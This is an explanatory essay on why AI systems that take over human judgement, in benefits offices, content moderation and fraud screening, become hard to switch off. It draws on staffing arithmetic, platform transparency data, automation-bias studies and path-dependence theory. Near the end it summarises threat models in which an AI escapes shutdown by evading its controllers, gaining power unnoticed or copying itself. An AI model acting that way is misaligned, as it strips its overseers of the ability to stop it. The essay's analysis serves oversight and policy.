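# Reliance on AI for Human Judgement and the Difficulty of Switching Systems Off

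## What does switching off an AI system mean, and why is it a problem?

Switching off an AI system means stopping all or part of a system that people already use, either temporarily or permanently. This has become a practical question because companies, public agencies and individuals now give AI systems decisions that people used to make case by case, such as whether a post breaks a website's rules or whether an insurer should pay a claim. Engineers can usually stop the software quickly. Most of the difficulty arises because staff have moved to other jobs, other programs need the system's output, and it may be unclear who is entitled to order the stop.

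### One claim, decided three ways

In a hypothetical but ordinary office, a caseworker at first handles a disability benefit claim by reading the form and the doctor's letters, phoning the claimant about a gap in the dates, checking the case against the rules, and writing a decision with reasons. Two caseworkers might disagree about the same file, but a supervisor or a tribunal can ask either of them to explain their decision.

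Then the office buys an AI tool that summarises the file, flags missing documents and recommends "grant" or "refuse". The caseworker still signs the decision, but how much they judge for themselves depends on details that don't appear on an organisation chart, such as whether they have time to open the original letters and whether managers demand explanations only from staff who depart from the recommendation. At this stage, an office can move a long way towards automation without anyone having chosen it.

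Later the office lets the software issue decisions itself. Claimants get an answer overnight, and a caseworker sees a file only if someone appeals.

Suppose an auditor finds that the software wrongly refuses people whose illness comes and goes. When the tool only gave advice, the office could have turned it off, and the caseworkers would have gone back to working from the letters, more slowly. After full automation, the office can still turn it off, but it no longer has enough caseworkers to decide the claims. Say it once had 60 caseworkers who each decided ten claims a day, and has kept 12 of them to handle appeals. If those 12 dropped every appeal, they could decide 120 of the 600 claims that arrive each day. The other 480 would pile up, reaching 9,600 in a month of 20 working days. The director has to weigh the people who would be left waiting for money against the people the software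 wrongly refuses.

### What exactly stops

"The AI" in that office is three things, and people can stop each of them separately. The *model* is the trained part, a large file of numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a claim file into an output such as a recommendation. The *service* runs the model for customers and consists of servers, accounts, usage limits and filters. The *workflow* is everything the office has arranged around the service, from the fields on the claim form to the rule that a score above some threshold triggers a payment.

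The office controls its workflow, so it can stop sending claims to the tool tomorrow without affecting anyone else's use of the model. The company that runs the service can close the office's account and keep running the model for other customers. The developer can retire the model and put a newer one behind the same service, and the office may notice only that some decisions come out differently. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters and run them, so the developer can stop offering it but cannot recall the copies.

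Stopping also comes in degrees.

| Action | Meaning | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Limiting how much work the system takes on | The software decides at most 100 claims a day |
| Restricting a use | Barring some tasks and allowing others | The software may grant claims but not refuse them |
| Rollback | Replacing the current version with an earlier one | The office returns to the version it ran before the spring update |
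| Suspension | A temporary stop, after which the same system may return | Automated decisions halt for six weeks while auditors reread old refusals |
| Withdrawal | The permanent end of a system's use or availability | The office ends the contract and removes the tool |

The milder actions usually get less attention than they deserve. The auditor complained about wrongful refusals, so the office could bar the software from refusing claims. If the software grants seven claims in ten, this would send 180 files a day to staff instead of 600. That is still more than 12 people can manage, but the office could plausibly hire enough staff to handle it. Rollback would help only if the earlier version lacked the fault. For emergencies, an organisation may also have a kill switch, a mechanism for quickly stopping or restricting a system.

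None of these actions determines who does the work afterwards. In *substitution*, the office replaces one AI system with another. In *reversion*, people decide the claims again. Substitution may require only a new contract and some testing. In the automated office, reversion means finding and training about 48 caseworkers. Either counts as a *fallback* only if someone has prepared it in advance to take over when a system stops.

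Replacing a model and returning its decisions to people also solve different problems. If one supplier's model is unreliable, a better model may be all the office needs. But a new model doesn't help a claimant who objects to a machine deciding at all. It may even have the same fault as the old one, if its developer trained it on the same past decisions. An organisation can truthfully say "We have stopped using that system" in both cases, so the statement is easy to misread. Changing suppliers in a weekend shows very little about whether an organisation could go back to having people make the decisions.

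### Three meanings of "cannot"

An official who says "we cannot switch it off" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

The official may mean that *there is no technical way to do it*. This is false for the benefits office, since a technician can cut the connection. It is true of copies of open-weight models on other people's computers, and it would be true of a system that could evade the people trying to stop it.

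More often, people mean that *the cost is too high*. That judgement is incomplete until someone has also estimated the cost of carrying on. Part of the cost of stopping is the switching cost, the one-off expense of moving to an alternative, which tends to grow as more things come to depend on the system. It also matters who bears each cost. Stopping would leave the office with a backlog and bad headlines, while the errors now fall on wrongly refused claimants and don't appear in the office's budget. A director can therefore honestly find the cost of stopping too high because the harm of carrying on falls on someone else.

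Or the official may mean that *nobody has the authority or the will to decide*. The caseworker who first spotted the pattern may want to stop the software but lack the power to, while the director may have the power but prefer to wait for another audit. New law or a better contract could give the caseworker that power, but it would not make the director more willing to act.

People shift between these meanings, sometimes to make a decision easier to defend. Someone questioned by a parliamentary committee would rather say that switching a system off was impossible than that it was expensive, and would rather say it was expensive than admit that nobody wanted to sign the order.

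### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, analysed the cost of changing an established technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He called the problem the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life people can change it easily, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have formed around it, and change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge gives the example of a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Nobody could yet regulate for the kind of city that cars would produce, and by the time that city existed, the cars were hard to remove.

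The benefits office has the same problem. Suppose 2% of claimants have an illness that comes and goes. A pilot of 200 claims would include about four of them, too few to show a pattern. At 600 claims a day, the software handles 12 such people daily, or 3,000 in a year of 250 working days, and the pattern becomes clear in the appeals. But the 60 caseworkers who were all still at their desks during the pilot are no longer there a year or two later.

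Collingridge advises choosing technologies, and ways of introducing them, that let people discover a mistake later and correct it cheaply. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma. For the office, his advice might mean keeping more caseworkers than it strictly needs, which is a real expense that would be easy to cut.

The dilemma is weaker for rollback and substitution of AI systems, because software is easier to change than a road network. A developer can alter a service for every customer overnight. This helps much less with reversion, which depends on trained people, who are scarce. The dilemma also assumes that early ignorance is unavoidable, so people may use it to excuse ignorance they could have avoided. The office, for example, could have tested the tool on old files from claimants with fluctuating illnesses before it went live. However, the early period when change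 is easy may be short for AI, because use can spread so quickly.

### How many people use AI now

OpenAI counts more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (December 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. In February the company had announced 900 million. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledges in its own research that one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. The number of actual people is therefore somewhat lower, though nobody outside the company can say by how much.

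AI use at work is common but mostly light. Gallup's tracker, *Artificial Intelligence*, shows that in August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% used it at least a few times a week, and 16% used it daily. Daily use reached 44% in technology and 29% in finance. Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), written for Gallup in November, reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in how much they collaborate or how much mental effort they make.

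The main US source on AI use by businesses is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau sends it to 200,000 businesses every two weeks and asks whether they used AI in any of their functions during the previous two weeks, according to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. In the latest results, 25.0% of businesses used AI and 28.2% expected to use it within six months, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, the share using AI is above 60%. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gave a range of 17% to 20% for December 2025 to May 2026, so use has risen quickly. Lichtenberg notes that current use is 2.3 percentage points above what firms predicted six months earlier.

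Comparisons over longer periods are unreliable because the Bureau has changed the wording of its question. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out much office work. Since October 19, 2026, following an executive order, it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", adding that this was formerly called AI. Willison wonders whether the new name will affect the answers, and that possibility is hard to rule out.

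Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively use AI, a much higher share than in the Census Bureau's survey. The two surveys cover different countries and use different questions, and their mix of firm sizes may also differ. AI use varies a lot with firm size. Willison calculates from the Bureau's data that about 41% of businesses with 250 or more employees use AI, against about 21% of those with five to nine.

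All of these surveys measure use, and frequent use does not by itself prove dependence. Someone who drafts every email with a chatbot uses AI daily but could lose it and be little more than irritated. To find out whether an organisation depends on a system, one has to ask whether the work would continue if the system stopped, how much slower or worse it would be, and who would do it.

The limited evidence suggests that most firms could still have gone back to working without AI in early 2026. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. If employment has not changed, the people who used to do the work are probably still at the firm, though they may have other duties by now. Among US firms that had adopted AI by January 2026, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions,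 according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on a supplement to the Census survey. When Gallup surveyed employees in May, only 14% of those in organisations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

Averages can hide deep dependence in some places, however. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a survey of 38,375 American adults, found that 55% of workers do not use AI even monthly. Only 9% save eight or more hours a week with it, but they account for more than half of all the hours saved. Without AI, those workers would have to find an extra working day each week to do the same work. Job losses are also uneven. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The economists see the drag on employment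 in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Their count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrank as people left. Where staff numbers have fallen, employers would have to recruit before they could go back to human work.

Adoption surveys are badly suited to finding such cases. An insurer that let software decide every claim, and kept no one who could take over, would count as one "yes" in the Census survey, the same as a bakery whose owner used a chatbot last week to write the menu.

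## Why does growth in volume push human judgement out?

Some organisations let software decide because they think it judges better than people. Others do so because each decision takes staff time, and as decisions multiply, the wage bill exceeds what the organisation is willing to pay. This is scalability pressure, the push to automate judgement because the number or speed of decisions exceeds what affordable human staff can handle.

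### The staffing formula

The number of reviewers an organisation needs at work each day is

W = N × t / m

where N is the number of decisions a day, t is the minutes a person spends on each, and m is the productive minutes each reviewer has in a day. Take a website that must judge 10 million posts a day. If a post takes one minute and a reviewer has 400 productive minutes, the site needs 10,000,000 × 1 / 400 = 25,000 reviewers. If the number of posts doubles, so does the workforce.

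Suppose each reviewer costs $120 a day and makes 400 decisions. Each decision then costs 30 cents, and a day's 10 million decisions cost $3 million. If software can make the same decisions for a tenth of a cent each, the bill falls to $10,000. Software that is noticeably worse than the reviewers can still look like a bargain at that price to whoever pays for it.

A common compromise is to let the software decide everything and have people check 1% of its decisions, which takes 250 reviewers. A random sample of 100,000 decisions a day is more than enough to measure how often the software is wrong, but it helps few of the people affected by its mistakes. If the software is wrong 2% of the time, it makes 200,000 mistakes a day, and the sample contains about 2,000 of them. The other 198,000 stand unless somebody appeals. If managers conclude from the sample that the software has to stop, the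 reviewers can take over only one hundredth of its work.

W counts only the people on shift, so a service that runs all week needs about 1.4 times as many on the payroll if each works five days in seven. The easiest number to change is t, because a manager who cannot hire can always ask for faster decisions.

### Content moderation in the European Union

Content moderation means deciding which posts, videos and comments break a platform's rules. Good figures on it exist because the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish them. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, the largest platforms must report at least every six months and describe their moderation teams and the error rates of their automated systems.

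TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, Social Media Today reports. TikTok had 3,738 moderators covering the EU, 64 more than half a year earlier but 41% fewer than the 6,354 it reported in October 2024.

The formula suggests that people could have made those decisions. The automated removals came to about 98 million in 181 days, or 540,000 a day. At one minute each, 1,350 reviewers on shift could have confirmed every removal before it took effect, which means about 1,900 on the payroll. A broader count raises the requirement. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found that TikTok's own report for the second half of 2025 listed 259 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms. Confirming all of those would take about 3,500 people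 on shift. One minute is only a guess, too long for a spam comment and too short for a livestream, and the existing moderators already have other work. Still, both estimates are in the thousands, and TikTok's EU moderation staff has shrunk by 2,600 since October 2024.

No human workforce could find the violations among everything people upload. TikTok removed 184 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.5% of all uploads, according to IT-Online. That implies roughly 410 million uploads a day, and watching each for one minute would take a million reviewers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* put the even larger output of Facebook and Instagram at "hundreds of billions" of pieces of content in three months. Volume therefore explains why machines do the searching, but it is a much weaker explanation of why they also make the final decision in 94% of removals.

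TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with the state's attorney general, describes how the company divides moderation between software and people. Software examines content before it appears and removes items it identifies as violations with high confidence. Human moderators review uncertain cases, appeals, some user reports and some videos that are becoming popular.

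At Meta, automation has reached the cases the company used to keep for people. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that the company would cut back on contractors such as Accenture, whose staff review posts by hand. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, said that by June large language models had taken over about half of the requests that human reviewers would otherwise have handled. Meta may cut human review by more than 90% for some types of content, and it hopes to save billions of dollars a year. The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, is broader than the plan, in which the 90% refers to the review of some content rather than to staff. Social Media Today found that Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 in March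 to about 5,900 in the company's next report.

Growth in volume cannot explain all of the shift away from human judgement. In *Trading nuance for scale?*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) counted 439 million moderation decisions by eight large platforms in the four months from late September 2023, or about 3.6 million a day. Trujillo and colleagues counted 630 million by the same platforms in the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day. The daily number of recorded decisions changed little between these periods, while TikTok cut thousands of moderators.

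The comparison is rough, because platforms fill in the EU's database carelessly. Trujillo and colleagues note that X labelled nearly all its decisions as manual although it made them almost instantly, and that Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated although their own reports describe extensive automation. But if the totals are roughly right, the falling cost per decision can keep pushing people out after volume stops growing.

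### Card payments, where people are too slow at any price

More money would buy more moderators, but it would not help with screening card payments for fraud, because the shopper is waiting at the till. Visa announced in 2019 that it had processed more than 127 billion transactions the year before, and that its AI had analysed each one in about a millisecond. At one minute per transaction, that volume would require about 870,000 reviewers on shift. Even with that many, each shopper would still wait a minute, because extra reviewers shorten the queue but not the time each decision takes.

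People get involved only after the software has screened the payments. Bank analysts investigate suspicious patterns, and the bank may text the cardholder, who is best placed to judge whether a purchase was genuine. If the screening software failed, a bank could fall back on cruder automatic rules, such as a spending limit, and accept more fraud or more wrongly declined cards, but it could not return the screening to people.

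### Cheap decisions create more decisions

When a decision costs 30 cents, a platform has good reason to judge only the posts that someone complains about. If the cost falls to a fraction of a cent, the platform can judge every post before publication, then the comments, then the popular videos a second time. *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, published by Mobile Marketing Reads, reports that TikTok's EU removals for the second half of 2025 included comments for the first time in its DSA reporting, so the published totals do not cover the same kinds of content in every period.

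Volume could grow in the same way at the benefits office from the earlier example. Once software can decide a claim for pennies, someone will suggest rechecking every existing award each month. The office pays benefits to 60,000 people, so this would add 3,000 decisions per working day to the 600 new claims. The office never had more than 60 caseworkers, and it would need 300 more to handle the extra decisions at ten a day each.

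People never examined every TikTok upload, so there is no former human process to restore at today's volume. A platform that turned off its classifiers would have to decide which judgements to stop making, and the same is true of the office and its monthly rechecks. Making fewer judgements may be acceptable, since nobody thought the office negligent when it reviewed awards less often. But the public may have come to expect the larger service, and officials would have to defend reducing it.

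Automated decisions also create work for people when users appeal them. Stieffatre reported for Agence Europe, using European Commission figures, that users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions in two years and platforms overturned 30% of them. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives a matching figure of almost 50 million reversals. People mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong, so the 30% doesn't measure the overall error rate. At five minutes per appeal, handling them properly would occupy about 2,800 reviewers every day.

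### Is the volume itself a choice?

In *Content Moderation, AI, and the Question of Scale* (2020), Tarleton Gillespie, a media scholar at Microsoft Research, disputes platforms' claim that their enormous size makes automation inevitable. Gillespie argues that size results from a business strategy of growth, and that a company that cannot moderate well at its present size may have reason to limit growth. Even if the software worked, that would not mean a platform should use it for everything. Gillespie would let automated tools handle the many obvious cases and leave contested ones to people, because a community has to keep arguing about what speech is acceptable.

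Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, similarly traces Meta's moderation problem to the company's own decisions to grow and add features. Platforms also choose some of the rules they enforce. Stieffatre reports the Commission's finding that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms and were not responses to reports of illegal content. But this figure overstates how much freedom platforms have, because some content that breaks their terms is also illegal. Trujillo and colleagues found that LinkedIn and Pinterest file content that breaks both the law and their terms under their terms. Snapchat marked 28.9% of its terms-based decisions as also involving illegal material.

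The best reply to Gillespie is that slower moderation harms people. TikTok reports that more than 96% of the content its software removed in 2024 came down before anyone had viewed it. If posts had to wait for human review, either users would wait to publish or strangers would see abuse before it was removed. Reviewing also harms reviewers. Heer quotes the technology writer Charles Arthur, who observes that critics object both when people have to look at the worst material and when AI does it instead. According to TikTok's filing, moderators removed 60% fewer shocking and graphic videos over the course of 2024 because software had taken on more of them.

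This reply is convincing for gore, nudity and copies of known abuse images. It is less convincing for hate speech or misinformation, where the decision depends on context and a mistake can silence someone who did nothing wrong. Gillespie most wants people to judge these cases, and Meta's staff report trouble with them. Employees told the Guardian that AI systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and that "skeleton teams" remain to deal with the results (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta responds that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

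Both accounts could be true, since a better average can hide worse results in smaller languages. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts its enforcement precision in the first half of 2026 at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in twelve was a mistake. A platform can also return some decisions to human reviewers, as YouTube did in 2020.

### Why a human signature may mean little

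Many organisations require a person to approve what their software proposes. Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green found that they assume people can tell when an algorithm's advice is wrong, though the evidence suggests that most people cannot do so reliably. The requirement can then do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt and by letting agencies and vendors shift the blame to whoever approved its advice. Green would require an agency to show in advance that the algorithm suits the task and that the proposed form of oversight works, and then to submit both claims to public review.

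A heavier workload leaves less time to judge each case. A caseworker who decides ten claims in a 400-minute day has 40 minutes for each. If managers expect 100 signatures a day because the software has "already done the work", the caseworker has four minutes for each. The office can still truthfully say that a person approves every decision, but four minutes is not long enough to read the doctor's letters and phone the claimant.

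*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without adequate checking. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that this is true of experts as well as novices. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

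Training does not seem to solve this. In a 2025 randomised trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed six written cases with a chatbot's advice. Doctors who received advice with errors planted in three cases scored 73%, while those who received advice without planted errors scored 85%.

Some experiments find no special deference to machines. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three studies in the Netherlands with almost 2,900 people, including civil servants, and found that participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. But the participants were answering a survey and had no backlog, so the studies are limited evidence of how a reviewer would treat an algorithm's advice on the 300th file of the day.

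Accurate software may make the reviewer's job harder. TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated EU enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 later proved accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads. A reviewer who approved everything unread would be right just as often. A shift of 400 decisions would contain about ten errors, with nothing to distinguish them from the correct decisions, and a reviewer who looked for them would fall behind colleagues who didn't. These reviewers would also struggle to take over if the software stopped, because each claim would again take 40 minutes instead of four. The office would have a tenth of the staff it needed, and some of them would be out of practice.

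### Does competition punish firms that keep people?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that an organisation could keep paying for slower human judgement. Their paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that people may lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small replacements, without any sudden takeover by AI. As AI gets better and faster at business decisions, they expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to face "a significant competitive disadvantage", perhaps to the point of failing. Firms can copy software cheaply, while a human expert takes years to train. Once firms and workers expect machines to take over a task, they also invest less in the skills it needs, which leaves fewer capable people and strengthens the case for automation. They don't expect close supervision to solve the problem either, because AI labour would be too fast,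 large and complex for people to oversee.

The adoption surveys described earlier are only weak evidence against this argument. They show that most US businesses do not yet use AI and that few executives have seen it change employment at their firms. If keeping people were already ruinous, firms would probably be moving faster. But Kulveit and colleagues are predicting what happens as AI becomes more capable, and the surveys do not measure whether firms with more human oversight are losing customers to firms with less.

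Companies that say competition forced them to replace human judgement are sometimes describing a choice about profit. It helps to look at where the penalty for keeping people would come from. A bank that made shoppers wait for a human fraud check would lose them to another card within days. Meta faces no such threat. It was worth $1.4 trillion when it stepped up its plan to replace reviewers, and 凤凰网科技 describes the change as part of a programme to lower operating costs while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spends billions on AI development. Rivalry in AI may well be behind the search for savings, but a company in that position could afford to keep its reviewers.

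Law can also remove the penalty by imposing the same cost on every competitor. The DSA requires platforms to have qualified staff supervise their decisions on users' complaints, and forbids them to rely on automation alone. A platform that pays for these staff is therefore at no disadvantage to rivals that obey the law. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this defence will last, because they expect companies that profit from replacing people to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

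## Why does a system become harder to remove the longer it runs?

An organisation that automates because of volume or competition can reverse the decision later, but doing so usually becomes more costly or harder as other things come to depend on the system. This process is called entrenchment. An organisation may therefore keep a system that it would have removed in the first month, even though the system does just as much harm as it did then.

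### When does removal pay?

In a simple model, removing a harmful system pays if

h × T > S

where h is the net harm that removal avoids each year, T is the number of years the system would otherwise have kept running, and S is the switching cost. The harm is "net" because h allows for what the system does well. If the benefits office's software costs wrongly refused claimants £6 million a year but saves £2 million a year in wages, h is £4 million.

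Suppose the office plans to use the software for five years. Switching away would cost £2 million on the first day, and that cost would grow by £3 million a year.

| When the office discovers the harm | Harm it can still avoid (h × T) | Switching cost (S) | Gain from removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | £20 million | £2 million | £18 million |
| After one year | £16 million | £5 million | £11 million |
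| After two years | £12 million | £8 million | £4 million |
| After three years | £8 million | £11 million | –£3 million |

After about two years and seven months, removing the software costs more than the harm it would still do. If the auditor reports after three years, the software has already done £12 million of net harm, and a director who compares the costs correctly will leave it running and accept another £8 million of harm.

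The result depends heavily on T, which is easy to underestimate. If the office would in practice renew the contract for another five years, then after three years T is seven rather than two, so removal saves £28 million at a cost of £11 million. Discounting, however, makes removal look worse. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* states the condition in present value, which counts money saved later for less than money spent now, and the office pays S at once but collects the savings over years.

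The model also adds together costs that fall on different people. Counting only the office's own budget, which excludes the claimants' £6 million, removing the system loses money even on the first day. The office is therefore reluctant to remove it from the start, and entrenchment adds to that reluctance.

### What makes the switching cost grow?

Other software is often the first to depend on a new system. At the office, the payments program reads the tool's recommendation, the program that writes letters reads its reason codes, and the fraud team sorts its queue by the tool's score. To remove the tool, engineers would have to find and rebuild each connection, and there may be no complete list of them. Most of these connections tie the office to one supplier, because a score of 0.8 from one model rarely means the same as 0.8 from another, so staff would have to reset every threshold to switch.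 The Pentagon faced this kind of dependence when it moved to phase out Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

Changes to procedures also tie the office to automation, whichever supplier it uses. The office might redesign its claim form for software and drop the box in which claimants described their bad days. The new form would work with any supplier's software, but a caseworker would have to phone claimants for the missing information.

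The office can become tied to one supplier if its data is stored in that supplier's format. Many AI tools store documents as *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a particular model computes to represent a text. A different model generally cannot use them, so a new supplier would have to process every original document again. Caseworkers also need the originals rather than the embeddings, so deleting the originals to save storage makes both substitution and reversion harder.

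Losing staff and records of reasoning mainly ties an organisation to automation. To return to human judgement, the benefits office would need to replace the 48 missing caseworkers and, once its old supervisors have retired, find people to train them. The remaining staff may be losing their skills. Their old files recorded phone calls and reasons, but an automated file may hold only a score and a date, so a caseworker reviewing an award from the automated years would have to start from scratch. A rival supplier's software needs none of these people and perhaps few of these records, so losing them hardly affects substitution.

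Users can organise to keep a system, defending either automation in general or a single product. Claimants who now get an answer overnight, and the charities that advise them, would object to a return to long queues but probably wouldn't care whose software decided. People attached to one chatbot may object even when its developer replaces it with a newer model.

### Path dependence and its critics

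Economists study a similar problem called *path dependence*, in which an outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives the best-known example, the standard QWERTY keyboard. The layout emerged from efforts to stop an early typewriter's typebars from jamming. Better mechanisms soon removed that problem, but touch typing had meanwhile developed on QWERTY machines. Offices bought these machines because typists knew the layout, which gave more people a reason to learn it.

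David identifies three causes of this lock-in. The parts of the system had to be compatible (technical interrelatedness), the system became cheaper to use as more people adopted it (economies of scale), and people could not easily recover what they had invested in learning it (quasi-irreversibility). David also observes that retraining typists was becoming more expensive while altering typewriters was becoming cheaper, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. The benefits office has the same asymmetry, so its substitution cost can fall while its reversion cost rises.

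Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed mathematically how an inferior technology can win. The economic historian Puffert reproduces one of Arthur's examples in *Path Dependence*. The first person to adopt technique A gets a payoff of 10, and the first to adopt technique B gets 4. Every ten adoptions raise A's payoff by 1 and B's by 3. After 90 adoptions, B's payoff would be 31 and A's only 19, so everyone would eventually do better with B. But the first adopter picks A because its payoff is higher at the start. Later adopters do the same, because A's payoff keeps rising while B's stays at 4, so B never gets the early adoptions it needs to overtake A.

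AI could fit this pattern if each new customer helps a developer improve its model, while human casework does not improve when offices abandon it. There is little direct evidence of this. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists path dependence among the mechanisms that amplify AI's environmental harms. It draws on a literature review and six interviews, which it presents as illustration and not as a measure of how often path dependence occurs.

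Many economists doubt that harmful lock-in is common. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) distinguishes three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In the second, people regret the choice but could not have known better when they made it. In the third, people could have recognised and achieved a better outcome but did not. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the third degree is very difficult to establish, and that writers often present evidence of the weaker forms as if it proved the third. A company that owns a superior product has a reason to prevent third-degree lock-in, since it can sell cheaply at first and recover the money later.

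Their objection seriously weakened the keyboard example. David had cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days. Puffert reports that Liebowitz and Margolis showed these experiments to be dubious and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates the advantage at about 10%. Puffert accepts that switching keyboards probably costs more than it gains.

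By this standard, the benefits office makes no mistake by keeping the software after three years, because removing it would cost £11 million and save £8 million. Any mistake came earlier. If the office could have found the fault by testing the tool on old files, the lock-in was avoidable and belongs to the third degree. If no reasonable test would have found it, the lock-in is second-degree. A system can therefore be hard to remove without being wrongly kept, and a critic of an entrenched system still has to estimate h, T and S.

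Some switching costs exist only because of rules that people could change, as in Puffert's example of British coal wagons. Into the mid-20th century, British railways hauled coal in small, antiquated wagons, many owned by the mines. Regulations required the railways to carry these wagons at set rates or compensate their owners, and larger wagons would have saved little until most of the old ones had gone. The historian Scott, whom Puffert cites, estimated that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. The small wagons survived until the government nationalised the mines and the railways after the Second World War. Another historian, Van Vleck, had defended them as convenient for small deliveries, but Scott found that few coal users benefited. Scott did not work out whether the savings would have justified the cost of changing the rules, so even this case may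 not meet Liebowitz and Margolis's full test. For an AI system, the equivalent of the wagon rules might be a contract with a large exit fee. The fee would count towards the office's S, but for society as a whole it only moves money from the office to the supplier.

### Sourbut on who would resist

Britain's Foreign Office once invited Oliver Sourbut to discuss AI, and officials asked him whether people could simply unplug a system that became too dangerous. In *Can't we just unplug it?*, Sourbut describes six properties that make this difficult. A system may gain power too fast for people to react, or without their noticing the danger. It may be robust, with no single point where people can stop it. Other things may depend on it. It may have defences such as weapons or legal protection, and it may copy itself or otherwise expand. Sourbut thinks any one of these properties, if strong enough,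 could make a system very hard to stop.

Dependence matters most for the AI systems that organisations use today. Sourbut compares it to a bank being "too big to fail", meaning that its failure would damage too many other things. This collateral damage makes removal less desirable, and in the model it is part of S. Some people may also lose a livelihood or a comfort, which gives them a reason to fight removal. Sourbut therefore asks who the "we" in "can't we just unplug it?" is. People struggle to agree on who should bear the burden even when the danger is fairly clear, as with fossil fuels and the climate. Sourbut expects less agreement about AI because its risks are more ambiguous.

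This adds to h × T > S the possibility that removal would bring a net benefit but still fail, because those who would lose from it are better organised than those who would gain. The tool's supplier knows what the office's contract is worth, while a wrongly refused claimant may not know that anyone else has the same complaint.

Sourbut expects developers to encourage dependence while they compete for market share. Sourbut predicts that the first serious resistance to unplugging AI may come from the collateral damage to those who depend on it, as much emotionally as economically. Sourbut argues by analogy, without measuring how dependent anyone is, and says little about substitution. If another AI system can take over the same afternoon, most of the collateral damage disappears, so dependence often makes automation in general harder to remove than any one product.

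### Who needs the revenue?

AI developers have made enormous spending commitments that they need future customers to pay for, as Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing show. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the company owes $900.9 billion under purchase and lease agreements, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Second Order by TKN's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) reports that at least $276.2 billion is due to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, although Anthropic pays only as they deliver it.

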